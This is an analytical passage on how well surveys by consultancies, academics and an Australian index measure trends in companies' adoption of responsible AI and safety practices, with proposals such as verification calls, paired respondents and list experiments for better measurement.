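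An earlier BCG survey shows how much such figures depend on the sample and the wording. Mills, Duranton and colleagues, in *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?*, surveyed managers and executives at 1,034 organisations that were already applying AI and had at least 2,000 employees. Of these, 35% said they had fully implemented responsible AI and 52% said they had partly done so, for a total of 87%. Combining this survey with the later ones would give a series of 87%, 52% and 85%, but the sharp fall from 87% to 52% almost certainly did not happen.

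#### Whether maturity went 16, 29, 25

BCG's article on the 2025 survey leaves out the 29% from 2023. The 16% is the share that BCG called "leaders" in 2022, and Mills, Singer and colleagues called the same 16% "fully mature" in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*. If the 25% measures the same thing, the share nearly doubled from 16% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, then fell to 25% in 2025.

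Under that reading, whether the surveys show a rise or a fall depends on the baseline. The rise from 16% to 25% has a 95% interval of about 6 to 12 points, so it is a real increase of more than half, and "slightly" understates it. The fall from 29% to 25% has an interval of about 0.5 to 7.5 points, so someone starting from 2023 could report a decline.

But BCG doesn't define "fully mature" in the later article, and the 2023 definition of a leader was odd. MIT Sloan Management Review explains that the researchers used k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups respondents with similar answers, on three survey questions. They asked for three groups and called the most mature one "leaders".

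Groups formed this way have no fixed cutoff score. Suppose nine companies score 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 9. The algorithm would class the top three as leaders. If every company improved by two points, the same three would still be the leaders, and the share of leaders would stay at a third. The share can also jump because the boundary between groups moved.

One of the three questions asked what respondents *personally* regarded as part of responsible AI, and the researchers recoded the answers to give personal and organisational views equal weight. An executive with a broad view of responsible AI could therefore help get a company classified as a leader even if the company had not changed.

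The surveys also had different respondents each year, and 278 of the 1,240 respondents in 2023 came from separate surveys in Africa and China. The method description doesn't mention weighting. A 13-point jump in one year more plausibly reflects a change in the sample or the clusters than a sudden improvement in practice.

There is more than one possible baseline for 2022. BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022) classes 16% of organisations as leaders but reports that 25% had "comprehensive" programmes. It adds that 79% of organisations with a programme had implemented it only on a limited scale, which leaves 11% of all organisations with an unrestricted one. The 2025 figure of 25% is more than double the 11%, moderately above the 16% and the same as the 2022 figure for comprehensive programmes.

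#### Growth, depth and the lack of a panel

BCG's series shows strong growth rather than a stall in the share of organisations with programmes, which rose from 52% in 2022 to 85% in 2025. The case for a stall in depth is better, because mature organisations made up 31% of those with programmes in 2022 and 29% in 2025. Organisations with mature programmes rose from 16% to 25% of all organisations, while those with less mature programmes rose from 36% to 60%. This pattern is expected when many companies start at once, and every older programme could still have improved. Only a survey that followed the same companies over time could show whether the programmes that were new in 2022 have since matured.

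BCG also writes that testing and evaluation are often underdeveloped or missing. This would be the article's most useful finding on safety, but BCG gives no percentage. In its 2023 survey, BCG reported that a fifth of organisations using other companies' AI tools didn't evaluate the risks of those tools at all. Organisations that used seven evaluation methods found lapses about twice as often as those that used three (51% against 24%). Repeating those two questions would provide better evidence of the depth of safety practice than counting leaders again.

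The series has no matching measure of AI use, so it can't settle whether safety practice is growing more slowly than AI.

### What the publishers sell

McKinsey and BCG advise companies on AI, including responsible AI. BCG's article on the 2025 survey recommends two of its own testing products: GenAI Evaluator and ARTKIT, an open-source toolkit for automated red-teaming. Finding that most competitors have started but few have finished is good for that business, as is finding that nobody has made progress since 2019.

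A firm's commercial interest is more likely to affect which comparison it publishes and how it describes the result than to make the percentages wrong. In 2023 BCG described the rise in leaders as "progress". Two years later, when it needed an example of shallow adoption, it described a nine-point rise as slight.

Claims that responsible AI is profitable deserve more suspicion than claims about how common it is. McKinsey reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI are more mature and far more likely to see large profits from AI, and it calls such investment "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But very large companies may have more money for both AI and its oversight. Stanford HAI found that 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most companies with revenue under $1 billion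 expected to spend less than $5 million.

McKinsey also writes that companies "increasingly" see AI trust as good for business. Stanford HAI's figures support this only in part. Among organisations with responsible AI policies, the share reporting that the policies improved operations went from 42% to about 40% between the two waves, and the share reporting more customer trust stayed at 34%, while the share reporting fewer incidents rose from 22% to about 28%. Across all organisations, the share reporting better operations rose from 32% to 36%, but more organisations had policies in the second wave.

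Stanford HAI isn't an independent check on McKinsey, even though it doesn't sell consulting, because the two share the survey. But it publishes the percentages for each risk and each answer, so readers can see that the number of risks companies address barely changed. McKinsey's article on the second wave doesn't mention this.

McKinsey helps companies adopt AI, but it does publish results that are awkward for that business. Tinkoff and colleagues report that only 37% of respondents credit AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

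## What surveys of engineers and product teams found

McKinsey and BCG mostly ask senior people whether their company does any safety work. Academic researchers have asked engineers and product teams more specific questions, such as whether they have a metric for fairness or test their AI agents on a fixed set of cases. The answers are a good guide to what some teams do, but it is hard to tell from them whether practice has changed, because researchers have rarely asked a second sample the same questions. The most direct attempt to do so reached only 21 people.

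### A fairness survey and its rerun

Before writing their survey, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams about fairness, especially about systems that work worse for some groups than for others. They mainly wanted to know what help the teams needed, but some survey questions also covered what teams already did.

Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". Of those asked, 49% said their team had found potential fairness issues in its products. Most of the others suspected their products had undetected issues. Only 23% said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same about running automated fairness tests.

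The last two figures come from only about 69 of the 267 respondents (26%), because the questionnaire branched and the rest didn't see those two questions. About 16 of the 69 had metrics. If nobody else in the sample had any, the share among all respondents would be about 6%.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how often teams act on the problems they find. About 31% of all respondents said their team had found fairness issues (49% of the 63% who saw the question), and 21% said their team had tried to address them. So up to a third of the teams that found a problem may not have tried to fix it, though some respondents may have skipped the later question. A survey that asks only whether teams test their systems would not measure this.

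About three years later, Oldfield put the same questions to a new sample. She advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people and approached over 100 directly, and 21 answered. With a sample that small, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. A share near 50% would have had to move by about 32 points from the original survey to give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

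| | Original survey | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Team prioritises fairness a lot or a great deal | 21% | 45% |
| Team doesn't prioritise fairness at all | 36% | 10% |
| Team has some control over data collection | 65% | 68% |
| Team considers fairness at that stage | 58% | about 50% |
| Team has fairness metrics | 23% | 30% |

Oldfield concluded that very little had changed overall. Her data can't establish that, because a sample of 21 is too small to detect most changes that matter. She ran no statistical tests, and the last three rows of the table are consistent with a large rise, a large fall or no change. For example, the true share of teams with fairness metrics in the rerun could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

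The first two rows are more informative, and they suggest growth. Random samples of these sizes would seldom differ by so much if nothing had changed. Differences between the respondents' employers don't obviously explain the gap either. Very large companies usually report more safety work, and the original survey had many more respondents from them, while half of Oldfield's respondents worked at firms with fewer than 250 employees.

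Recruitment might explain it, though. Oldfield circulated the survey through a research network and a conference on trust in technology, and people in those circles probably care more about fairness than most engineers do. The two rows also measure how much teams prioritise fairness, not whether they test for it.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. A larger share of Oldfield's respondents had found fairness issues during development or after launch, which she took as a sign that little had improved. But teams that test more also find more issues, as BCG saw when it compared organisations using seven evaluation methods with those using three. More of Oldfield's respondents had found issues by running automated tools, which is consistent with increased testing.

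Oldfield also ran a more general survey on perceptions of AI. Some practitioners who had declined the rerun, partly for fear of how their employers would react, answered similar questions in this survey. Among its 19 respondents who worked on AI products, 84% said they considered fairness during development, compared with about 50% in the rerun. The wording may have differed slightly, but the same researcher ran both surveys at about the same time and recruited through much the same channels. The gap of about 34 points is larger than any change since the original survey shown in the table.

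### A survey of engineering practices

The Leiden and Radboud researchers started with a much better baseline for measuring change. For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, they asked 313 practitioners to rate their team's adoption of each of 29 practices as "not at all", "partially", "mostly" or "completely".

These answers support very different adoption rates, depending on which ones count as adoption. About 10% of respondents said their team had completely adopted basic checks on data from outside sources. The share rises to 34% if "mostly" is also counted, and to 66% if "partially" is counted as well.

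The researchers reported most of their results as ranks. Continuously measuring a model's quality during training came 4th out of 29, and monitoring deployed models came 12th. Enforcing fairness and privacy came 21st. Automated regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, came 27th.

Ranks are almost useless for detecting a stall. If the share of teams with each practice rose by 20 percentage points, every rank would stay the same. A practice could also fall in the ranking while spreading quickly, because others spread faster. The researchers published their data and code, so anyone can calculate the shares.

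Serban, van der Blom and colleagues then extended their questionnaire in *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (2021), adding 14 practices closer to AI safety, including testing training data for social bias, assessing risks and having outsiders audit the system. They received 103 answers in three months, of which 42 were complete enough to use.

Adoption of the new practices was low. Assuring the application's security was the least common, and risk assessments and outside audits were also rare. More teams had established responsible AI values or a process for deciding trade-offs. With 42 respondents, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is precise enough to separate the most common practices from the rarest but not to rank those in between.

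Low adoption can also mean that a practice doesn't apply. The questionnaire let respondents say that their team didn't use personal data, or data with attributes that could lead to discrimination, and more than a fifth did so. Fewer people chose the equivalent answer for privacy-preserving techniques. Serban and colleagues suspect that some teams with no personal data answered "not at all" instead. If so, the survey understates adoption among teams that need those techniques.

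#### Whether they repeated it

Serban and colleagues planned to repeat the survey at regular intervals to monitor trends, but they don't appear to have done so. SE-ML invites visitors to its web page for *The 2020 State of Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* to take the survey and contribute to "future versions" of the report, but no later edition seems to have followed.

The team published more analyses. *The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2022) found that teams tended to neglect trustworthiness practices. It refers to one large survey and doesn't mention a second wave. A 2024 journal article by Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, *Software engineering practices for machine learning*, has the subtitle "Adoption, effects, and team assessment", which covers the same topics.

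For a master's thesis at Leiden, *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams*, Deve (2024) had 378 responses to the first questionnaire and 126 to the extended one. The second figure is only 23 more than the 103 that Serban and colleagues reported in 2021. Deve wanted to build a maturity model, so the thesis pools the two sets of responses instead of comparing them.

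To make the answers consistent, Deve kept only the questions that appeared in both questionnaires, which removed all 14 trustworthiness practices. The thesis also excludes teams that skipped a shared question or gave an answer outside the four-step scale, such as "not applicable". Of the 139 remaining teams, 69% had at least "mostly" adopted continuous measurement of model quality, 58% monitoring of deployed models, 39% fairness and privacy enforcement, and 30% automated regression tests.

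These figures could easily give the false impression that practice has stalled. In both the 2020 paper and Deve's 2024 thesis, 34% of respondents had at least mostly adopted the checks on outside data. But three-quarters of the responses Deve started with came from the first questionnaire, so both figures are based mostly on the same survey.

Treating the two questionnaires as two waves and comparing them on the 28 practices they share would reliably detect only large changes. The first had 313 usable responses and the second had 42, so a practice with adoption near 50% would have to move by about 23 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The waves would also be only about a year apart, and few practices spread that fast.

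### What 161 studies found about change

Interviewers can notice changes that a fixed questionnaire would miss. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers from 2020 and 43 from 2023. At most 43 developers can have taken part in both rounds, so the second round did not include everyone from the first.

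Vaast asked how developers experience and deal with situations in which there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. The answers could show whether developers think about their responsibilities differently after three years, but not whether their teams have adopted safety practices, because a developer may worry more about harm in 2023 than in 2020 and still work on a team that does no testing.

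Deng and colleagues looked for change across a much larger body of research. They started with 45 studies they already knew, searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research published from 2018 to August 2025 on people working in industry. Two of them annotated the studies and grouped the findings into themes, which the whole team then discussed and revised.

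They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and its importance. The work had become more professional and routine, and companies were making more use of toolkits, guidelines, documentation and policies. Practitioners had also begun to involve people outside their teams, such as data annotators, users and experts in the field where the system would operate.

The studies also describe persistent barriers. Many practitioners lack training or support from their organisation, and the available tools often don't fit their product, their industry or the way their team works. Practitioners who try to involve outsiders often have difficulty too.

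Persistent barriers aren't evidence that adoption has stalled. A team has to try a toolkit before it can complain that the toolkit doesn't suit its product, so these complaints may become more common as tools spread. Oldfield's conclusion has the same weakness, since she based it partly on practitioners still asking for guidance and tools. Unmet needs show that the work is still hard, but the number of teams doing it could still have doubled.

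#### How much weight the review can bear

The review is useful partly because Deng and colleagues drew on academic studies, so their findings don't depend on McKinsey's samples or BCG's definitions of maturity. Like the company surveys, they found that policies and formal programmes have spread, and that much of the work remains shallow. This makes it less likely that the growth is just an artefact of how one publisher words its questions.

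Only 2 of the 161 studies appeared in 2019 and 11 in 2020, while 107 appeared in 2023 or later. Evidence about the early years therefore depends on a few research teams and the companies that gave them access. The growing number of studies mainly reflects researchers' interest and is not evidence that safety practice grew.

Most of the evidence comes from 106 interview studies, which averaged 27 participants each and had roughly 2,900 in total. The 28 survey studies averaged 201 respondents, but a few samples of around 1,000 account for much of the survey total.

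Differences in recruitment are a bigger problem than small samples when comparing these studies. If 2 of 27 interviewees used a fairness toolkit in one study and 12 of 27 did in another five years later, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the increase could arise because the first study recruited through a general software group and the second through a responsible AI conference, where nearly everyone has tried a toolkit.

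The professionalisation that Deng and colleagues describe could create a bias of this kind by itself. In 2019, researchers studying responsible AI often had to interview product managers and engineers who did the work on the side. Once companies create dedicated roles, researchers can recruit the people who hold them. Those people have better training and more time, so the interviews would suggest progress even if nothing had changed for ordinary engineers. The new roles are a real change, but they don't show how many products companies test.

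The studies also cover some places much better than others. About 80% included participants from the United States and 39% from the United Kingdom or Europe, but only 9 of the 161 included participants from Asia. Trends among American technology companies may therefore not apply to manufacturers in Japan or banks in India.

The review is therefore good evidence against the claim that nothing has changed since 2019, at least in the companies that researchers study. It is weaker evidence about how far particular practices have spread, or whether they have kept up with AI use, because it mainly reports themes rather than adoption rates.

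### How teams test AI agents

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how teams evaluate AI agents that people already use. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot, and from interviews with the teams behind 20 systems, 14 of them in production.

The survey found that 74% of the deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. Teams used other methods, such as having a language model grade the agent's output, as additional checks. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 75% had no formal benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for scoring each version). Those teams relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions.

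Teams among the 75% without a benchmark may still evaluate their agents. An A/B test with clear criteria is an evaluation, though an expert trying the agent for ten minutes and saying it seems better may not be. The imaginary furniture retailer, with its 500 old customer questions, would belong to the 25% with a benchmark, even though its test is fairly simple. According to Pan and colleagues, teams often go without a benchmark because few existing ones suit their task and creating a new one is hard.

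"Human evaluation" also covers different activities. One interviewed team built an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. If experts grade 200 saved requests before each new version goes live, they are evaluating the system. If a clinician checks every request before sending it, the clinician may catch most errors, but nobody necessarily learns how often the agent makes them. A survey that counted both as human evaluation could record no change when a team stopped grading and relied only on the clinician's checks.

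A team that relies mainly on human judgement may still have people check only one output in fifty.

#### Safety through limits

Many of the teams reduced risk by restricting what their agents could do. Sixty-eight percent of the deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. Just over half mainly served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they often released agents internally first because mistakes would do less harm there and people could watch the agents more closely.

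These limits matter for safety, but they rarely appear in surveys of responsible AI. A company that lets only trained staff use its refund agent may run less risk than one that tests the agent on 500 cases and then lets customers use it unsupervised, but the second company would probably score higher on these surveys.

Limits also make future trends hard to interpret. Suppose the share of agents that rely mainly on human evaluation falls from 74% to 50% by the next wave. Teams might have built good automated tests, which would be progress, or they might have removed the people who checked the output because checking took too long. To tell which happened, researchers would have to ask what replaced the human evaluation and what the agents can now do without approval.

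Evaluations of agents can also go out of date quickly. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they kept old models running because a newer model would break the agent, and that their instructions and evaluations had become tied to one model's behaviour. So a team can evaluate its agent thoroughly and still learn little about how it will work with the model they switch to next month. "Did you rerun and update your tests the last time you changed the model?" would be a better survey question than "Do you evaluate your agents?"

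#### How precise the figures are

Every question in the survey was optional, so the number of answers varied: 66 people gave their reasons for building an agent, while 53 said how long a response could take. The 74% figure on evaluation has a margin of error of about 9 points if all 86 people answered that question, and about 12 points if only 53 did. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, a share with a 95% interval of about 53% to 89%.

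These intervals don't account for the effects of recruitment, which may be larger. Pan and colleagues say their work documents the leading edge of practice, and their main results exclude teams whose agents never reached a pilot. Less experienced teams may well do less testing. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025, so the results are more than a year old, and many teams have had time to change their methods.

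Vendors have surveyed larger samples. Pan and colleagues mention a 2024 survey in which LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and testing agents, asked 1,300 professionals about their motivations and challenges. If a vendor asked that many developers about evaluation every year, it could measure the trend more precisely than any academic team has so far.

Even a precise series of vendor surveys could show evaluation becoming more common when no team had changed its practice. This could happen if the vendor's own customers, who probably run more evaluations than other developers, made up a growing share of respondents. The vendor could avoid this by publishing separate figures for customers and non-customers. It also has a commercial reason to ask about the features it sells, so "evaluation" in its questionnaire may mean using a particular kind of software. A team that grades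 outputs in a spreadsheet might then answer that it doesn't run evaluations.

### Red-teaming under other names

Surveys of engineers contain very little about red-teaming. None of the 43 practices in the Leiden and Radboud questionnaires mentions it by name. The closest is assuring application security, which includes penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and making models robust against attack. It was the least adopted of the 14 trustworthiness practices in 2021. That suggests testing AI systems by deliberately attacking them was rare among the 42 respondents, but a team could have tried to provoke offensive answers from its chatbot without counting this as security.

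Some teams were doing something like red-teaming before the term became common in AI. One interviewee told Holstein and colleagues in 2018 that their team collected every offensive output anyone could think of and then tested for it. Several teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong with a product so they could watch for it. The interviewee's colleague pointed out that the method is weak because no single team has expertise in every kind of bias, especially across cultures.

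An engineer on that team would probably have answered no to "Do you red-team?" in 2018 and yes today, even if the meetings had never changed. A survey question that used only the term "red-team" would therefore overstate how much the practice had grown.

Reuel and colleagues included red-teaming by name in their 2024 survey, but they surveyed senior leaders, and did so only once. Deng and colleagues used "red teaming" as a search term, so their review covers studies of how people do this work. Such studies can show whether red-teamers have enough time or whether anyone fixes the problems they find, but not what share of teams red-team or whether that share is growing.

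### Which practices have a usable trend

The surveys of engineers show no reliable trend in evaluation, red-teaming, model cards or monitoring. The priority that teams give to fairness has been measured twice and appears to have risen, but one of those measurements comes from only 21 people. For awareness, formal roles and the use of toolkits, the review reports the direction of change but not the rate. Most of the specific practices have been measured only once, and researchers could use those results as a baseline.

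How useful each baseline is depends partly on its size. The random error in a first wave never goes away, so even a repeat with 100,000 respondents could detect only changes above a certain size. For an 80% chance of detection, that minimum is about

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the share in the first wave and n is the number of people who answered. The table gives the result for five of the readings, on the generous assumption that both samples are random.

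| Practice | First reading | Answers | Smallest change that a huge repeat could detect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has fairness metrics | 23% | about 69 | 14 points | Holstein and colleagues |
| Monitors deployed models | 58% | 139 | 12 points | Deve |
| Runs automated regression tests | 30% | 139 | 11 points | Deve |
| Relies mainly on human evaluation of agents | 74% | up to 86 | 13 points | Pan and colleagues |
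| Has no benchmark for agents | 75% | 20 | 27 points | Pan and colleagues |

These rows shouldn't be read as a trend. In Deve's data, 69% of teams continuously measured the quality of their models. Five years after the first of those responses, only 25% of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a benchmark for their agents. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that teams tested less, because the first figure mostly describes models with a clear right answer, such as whether a transaction was fraudulent, which makes quality easy to score. An agent that drafts an insurance request is harder to score because it can go wrong in many ways and several different drafts could be acceptable.

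The surveys provide a baseline for only one narrow documentation activity. In 2020, the least adopted of the 29 engineering practices was assigning each feature (input variable) an owner and recording why the model uses it. In Deve's pool, 28 of 139 teams (20%) had at least mostly done this. Such notes help the next engineer who works on the model, but a customer couldn't learn from them what the model is for or how well it performed in tests, as they could from a model card.

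The easiest way to measure a real trend would be to repeat the 2020 engineering survey. Its questions and data are public, it already covers monitoring and regression tests, and its four-step scale would show whether teams had moved from "partially" to "completely". Using all 313 original responses instead of Deve's 139 would lower the smallest detectable change for regression tests from 11 points to about 7. For a repeat with 313 new respondents, it would be about 10 points. Researchers would need to recruit through similar channels and compare teams of similar size and experience, because larger teams reported more practices in 2020. They could add the 14 trustworthiness practices, but there are only 42 complete answers from 2021, so the repeat would mostly serve as a new baseline for those.

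## Checking survey answers against documents and systems

Even a faithful repeat of the 2020 engineering survey would record only what people say their teams do. Self-report validity is how closely such answers match what the teams actually do, and nobody seems to have published a study that measures it directly for AI safety practices. The available checks are weaker, such as comparing different answers within one survey or comparing survey answers with public documents.

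### Why a "yes" can be wrong

Suppose a survey asks an executive at the imaginary furniture retailer whether the company tests its chatbot before each update. The executive ticks "yes", though nobody has run the test of 500 old customer questions since the launch.

An executive who reports on a survey that the company runs a test might be lying to make the company look good. Or the team may have stopped running the test without telling the executive. Or the executive may know that an employee types in a few questions before each update, and count that as testing. The survey would record adoption in all three cases, though the executive is insincere only in the first.

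Nonresponse also distorts surveys, and practitioners told Oldfield that one reason they didn't answer was fear of their employer's reaction. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies test their AI systems, and 20% of those companies answer a survey, compared with 10% of the companies that don't test. The researchers get 60 answers from companies that test and 70 from companies that don't. Even if every answer is accurate, they will report that 46% of companies test, when the true figure is 30%.

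### Which errors distort the trend

For a yes-or-no question, the share of firms that report a practice is

reported share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of firms that really have the practice, a is the share of those firms that say yes, and b is the share of the other firms that say yes anyway. In these invented cases, a is always 95%:

| | Firms with the practice | Other firms that say yes | Reported share |
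|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 20% | 30% | 43% |
| Second wave, practice spreads and errors stay the same | 30% | 30% | 49.5% |
| Second wave, practice is flat and "no" gets harder to say | 20% | 40% | 51% |
| Second wave, practice spreads and people answer more strictly | 30% | 15% | 39% |

Constant errors affect the level most, since the survey gives 43% when the truth is 20%, but they also shrink the trend. The formula multiplies any real change by a − b, which is 0.65 here, so a real rise of 10 points appears as 6.5 points. Slow growth can therefore look like a stall, because researchers would need more than twice as many respondents to detect the rise than they would without the errors.

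Survey errors are worse when they change between waves, because they can distort the trend. After a scandal or a new law, executives may be less willing to admit that they don't test, so the survey shows growth that didn't happen. Publicity can also teach people what a proper test involves. Those who used to count a few typed questions as a test then answer no, and reported adoption can fall even as real adoption rises.

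A change in which companies respond can have the same effect. If bad publicity halved the response rate among companies that don't test, from 10% to 5%, the survey's figure for testing would rise from 46% to 63% with no change in practice.

Respondents may have changed how they answer in Australia, where the government published its voluntary AI safety standard between the last two waves of the Responsible AI Index. Among organisations using AI, the share with an AI strategy for all their divisions fell from 49% to 37%. Fifth Quadrant suggests that organisations became more cautious about claiming to have such a strategy as they learned what one involves. That's plausible, but almost any decline could be explained this way. The flat index could hide real growth if respondents also became stricter in judging their safety practices, or a real decline if they became more reluctant to answer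 "no".

### The Australian confidence gap

In a post on the 2025 index, Fifth Quadrant (2025) wrote that 58% of organisations claim confidence in human oversight, "yet only 23% have fully implemented it". The size of this gap depends heavily on which questions are compared, so it may not directly measure how much organisations overrate themselves.

Respondents rated their organisation's performance from 0 to 10 on human control or intervention mechanisms that deal with system errors or unintended consequences. The 58% is the share who chose 8 or higher, which Fifth Quadrant labels "high confidence".

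The 23% is for the item on oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems, and many systems may not need such measures. If an employee reads every message the retailer's chatbot drafts before it goes out, the retailer could reasonably give itself a 9 for human control without having any of them.

The same survey also asked about mechanisms that allow human intervention in critical AI decisions, and 37% of organisations had implemented them. The wording of this item is much closer to that of the confidence question, and using it reduces the gap from 35 points to 21.

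Counting organisations that had done at least one of the two narrows the gap further, to somewhere between 21 points and nothing, because their share is between 37% and 60% depending on how much the groups overlap. Organisations that do one responsible AI practice tend to do others, so the overlap is probably large and some gap is likely. Counting ratings of 6 and 7 as confidence would widen the gap again, since 88% gave a rating of at least 6.

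The choice of item matters for other practices too:

| Self-rating | Rated 8 to 10 | Item used for the published gap | Another item in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control and intervention | 58% | Measures for self-learning or autonomous systems: 23% (gap of 35 points) | Human intervention in critical decisions: 37% (gap of 21) |
| Explaining decisions and letting people contest them | 57% | Recourse if a system harms the public: 30% (gap of 27) | Materials that explain inputs and decisions: 42% (gap of 15) |
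| Structured records to show compliance | 52% | Documentation of the development process: 49% (gap of 3) | Structured records of AI system use: 32% (gap of 20) |

For record-keeping, comparing the items with the most similar wording gives a much larger gap than the one Fifth Quadrant published. Fifth Quadrant therefore doesn't seem to have picked items just to make gaps look large, though its choices still determine which problems look urgent.

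One published gap also appears to be a mistake. The gap table lists 33 points for testing and monitoring, which Fifth Quadrant names as one of the two largest gaps. But the shares printed beside it imply gaps of 20 points for testing and 25 for monitoring, or about 23 on average. That would be smaller than the gaps for data governance, contestability and accountability.

The evidence of overrating is firmer for the 70 organisations in the Emerging segment, which have implemented only four or five of the 45 practices on average. In this segment, 40% rated their human control at 8 or higher, but only 17% had mechanisms for human intervention. Since that was among the segment's three most common practices, no more than 17% can have had the narrower measures. Therefore at least 6% of the segment, or about four organisations, and probably more, must have rated themselves highly without having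 either.

#### Agreeing with a principle

In the same survey, 80% of respondents agreed that they have a timely process for people to challenge the use or outcomes of their AI systems, but only 36% said their organisation had developed a formal process for individuals or businesses to challenge AI-driven decisions. At least 44% of the sample therefore agreed with the general statement without reporting the specific practice. Some may have had an informal process in mind, such as a customer service address.

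The survey has eight general statements like this, each tied to one of Australia's AI ethics principles. On average, about 70% of Emerging organisations agreed with each statement, compared with 91% of Leading ones. Yet Leading organisations had implemented about seven times as many practices as Emerging ones. A reader can therefore learn very little about what an organisation does from its agreement with the statements.

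An older pair of figures seems to be based on these statements. Western Independent's *AI accountability in business*, a news article about the 2024 index, reports that 78% of businesses agreed with the responsible AI statements and 29% had implemented the practices. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* gives an earlier pair, with 82% of businesses believing they practise responsible AI and under 24% having concrete measures. Someone could add the 2025 averages, about 80% for the statements and 32% for the practices, and conclude that the gap had narrowed from 58 points to 49 and then 48.

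The earliest pair can't be compared with the others. It probably comes from the old list of 13 actions. In 2022, the average organisation had taken three of those, or 23%.

Even the two later pairs of figures may not be comparable. The 2024 average of 12 practices out of 38 is 32%, so the published 29% must come from a different calculation. With the simple average for both years, implementation stayed at 32%, agreement rose by about two points, and the gap between them hardly changed.

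These gaps cannot show that the lower figure is right, because each respondent gave both answers in the same 15-minute survey. A respondent who exaggerates the company's human control could also tick a specific practice that nobody carries out.

### Asking for a date and a record

The simplest improvement is to also ask when the last test took place and what record of it exists. The retailer's executive would then have to write "at launch, two years ago" or ask the chatbot team. Giving a false date is also a more deliberate lie than ticking "yes", so fewer people are likely to do it.

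Researchers can then check some of the answers. Suppose 280 of 400 firms, or 70%, say they test their AI before each release. The researchers randomly choose 50 of the firms that said yes and 50 that said no, and ask each to show its latest test results on a video call. If 30 of the 50 "yes" firms and 2 of the 50 "no" firms can do so, the corrected share is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 43%

with a margin of error of about 10 points. The calls have to be repeated in every wave, because the share of "yes" answers that hold up may change. If it fell from 60% to 50%, a constant 70% in the survey would hide a drop of about seven points.

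A missing record doesn't prove that a test never happened, since a small team might run one and fix the faults without writing anything down. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 empirical studies. They warn that details of the development process can be very hard to reconstruct if nobody records them at the time. Researchers should therefore report three groups separately: firms with a record, firms that describe a recent test but have no record, and firms that refuse to show anything.

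### Asking two people at the same company

Researchers could also put the same question to an executive and an engineer at each company. Here are invented answers from 100 companies, asked whether they test their main AI system before each release:

| | Engineer says yes | Engineer says no |
|---|---|---|
| Executive says yes | 30 | 30 |
| Executive says no | 5 | 35 |

A survey of the executives would give 60%, and a survey of the engineers 35%. The pairs agree at 65 companies, but they would agree at about 47 by chance if everyone answered at these rates without knowing anything about the company.

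In most of the disagreements, the executive says yes and the engineer says no. The executives may be overstating what happens, or the engineers may not know about tests that another team runs. Short calls to the 35 companies where the answers differ would help to settle this. Both people need to answer about the same named system. Otherwise the executive may be thinking of the company's best-tested product and the engineer of the one they are working on.

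Agreement isn't proof either. Both people may believe that the vendor tests every update when the vendor doesn't.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit to something without their individual answers revealing it. Researchers randomly split 800 executives in half. One half gets four harmless statements, such as "our company has more than one office". The other half gets the same four and a fifth: "in the past year we launched an AI system without testing it." Each executive reports only how many of the statements are true.

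If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30% of companies launched an untested system. If only 12% admit this when asked directly, an estimated 18% of companies are hiding it.

List experiments give imprecise estimates. If the counts have a standard deviation of about one, the 30% estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The margin for a change between two waves is about 20 points, and reducing it to 5 would take more than 12,000 executives per wave. A list experiment can show that a direct question badly understates a problem, but it measures trends poorly. It also doesn't correct sincere mistakes, because an executive who wrongly believes that the company tests its AI will still give the wrong count.

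### Interviews that outsiders score

The World Management Survey, which economists began in the early 2000s to compare how well companies are run, has interviewers score managers' answers instead of asking managers to score themselves. The interviewers ask open questions and rate the answers from 1 to 5 against a written guide. The managers don't know they are being scored, and the interviewers don't know how well the company performs financially.

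For the retailer's chatbot, an interviewer might ask, "What did you do the last time you changed the model?" An answer such as "we tried it and it seemed fine" would score 1. A fixed set of questions run only at launch might score 3. To score 5, the team would need to run the test at every change, keep the results and describe a launch it delayed because of them. Asking this way makes it harder for managers to exaggerate, because they don't know which details will count and, if they know little, they soon run out of details to give.

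The survey's founders tested how repeatable the scores were by having a second interviewer speak to a different manager at 64 firms. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the variation in a single interview's score came from the particular manager or interviewer rather than from the firm. That is good consistency for a measure of something as vague as management, but consistent scores can still be inaccurate.

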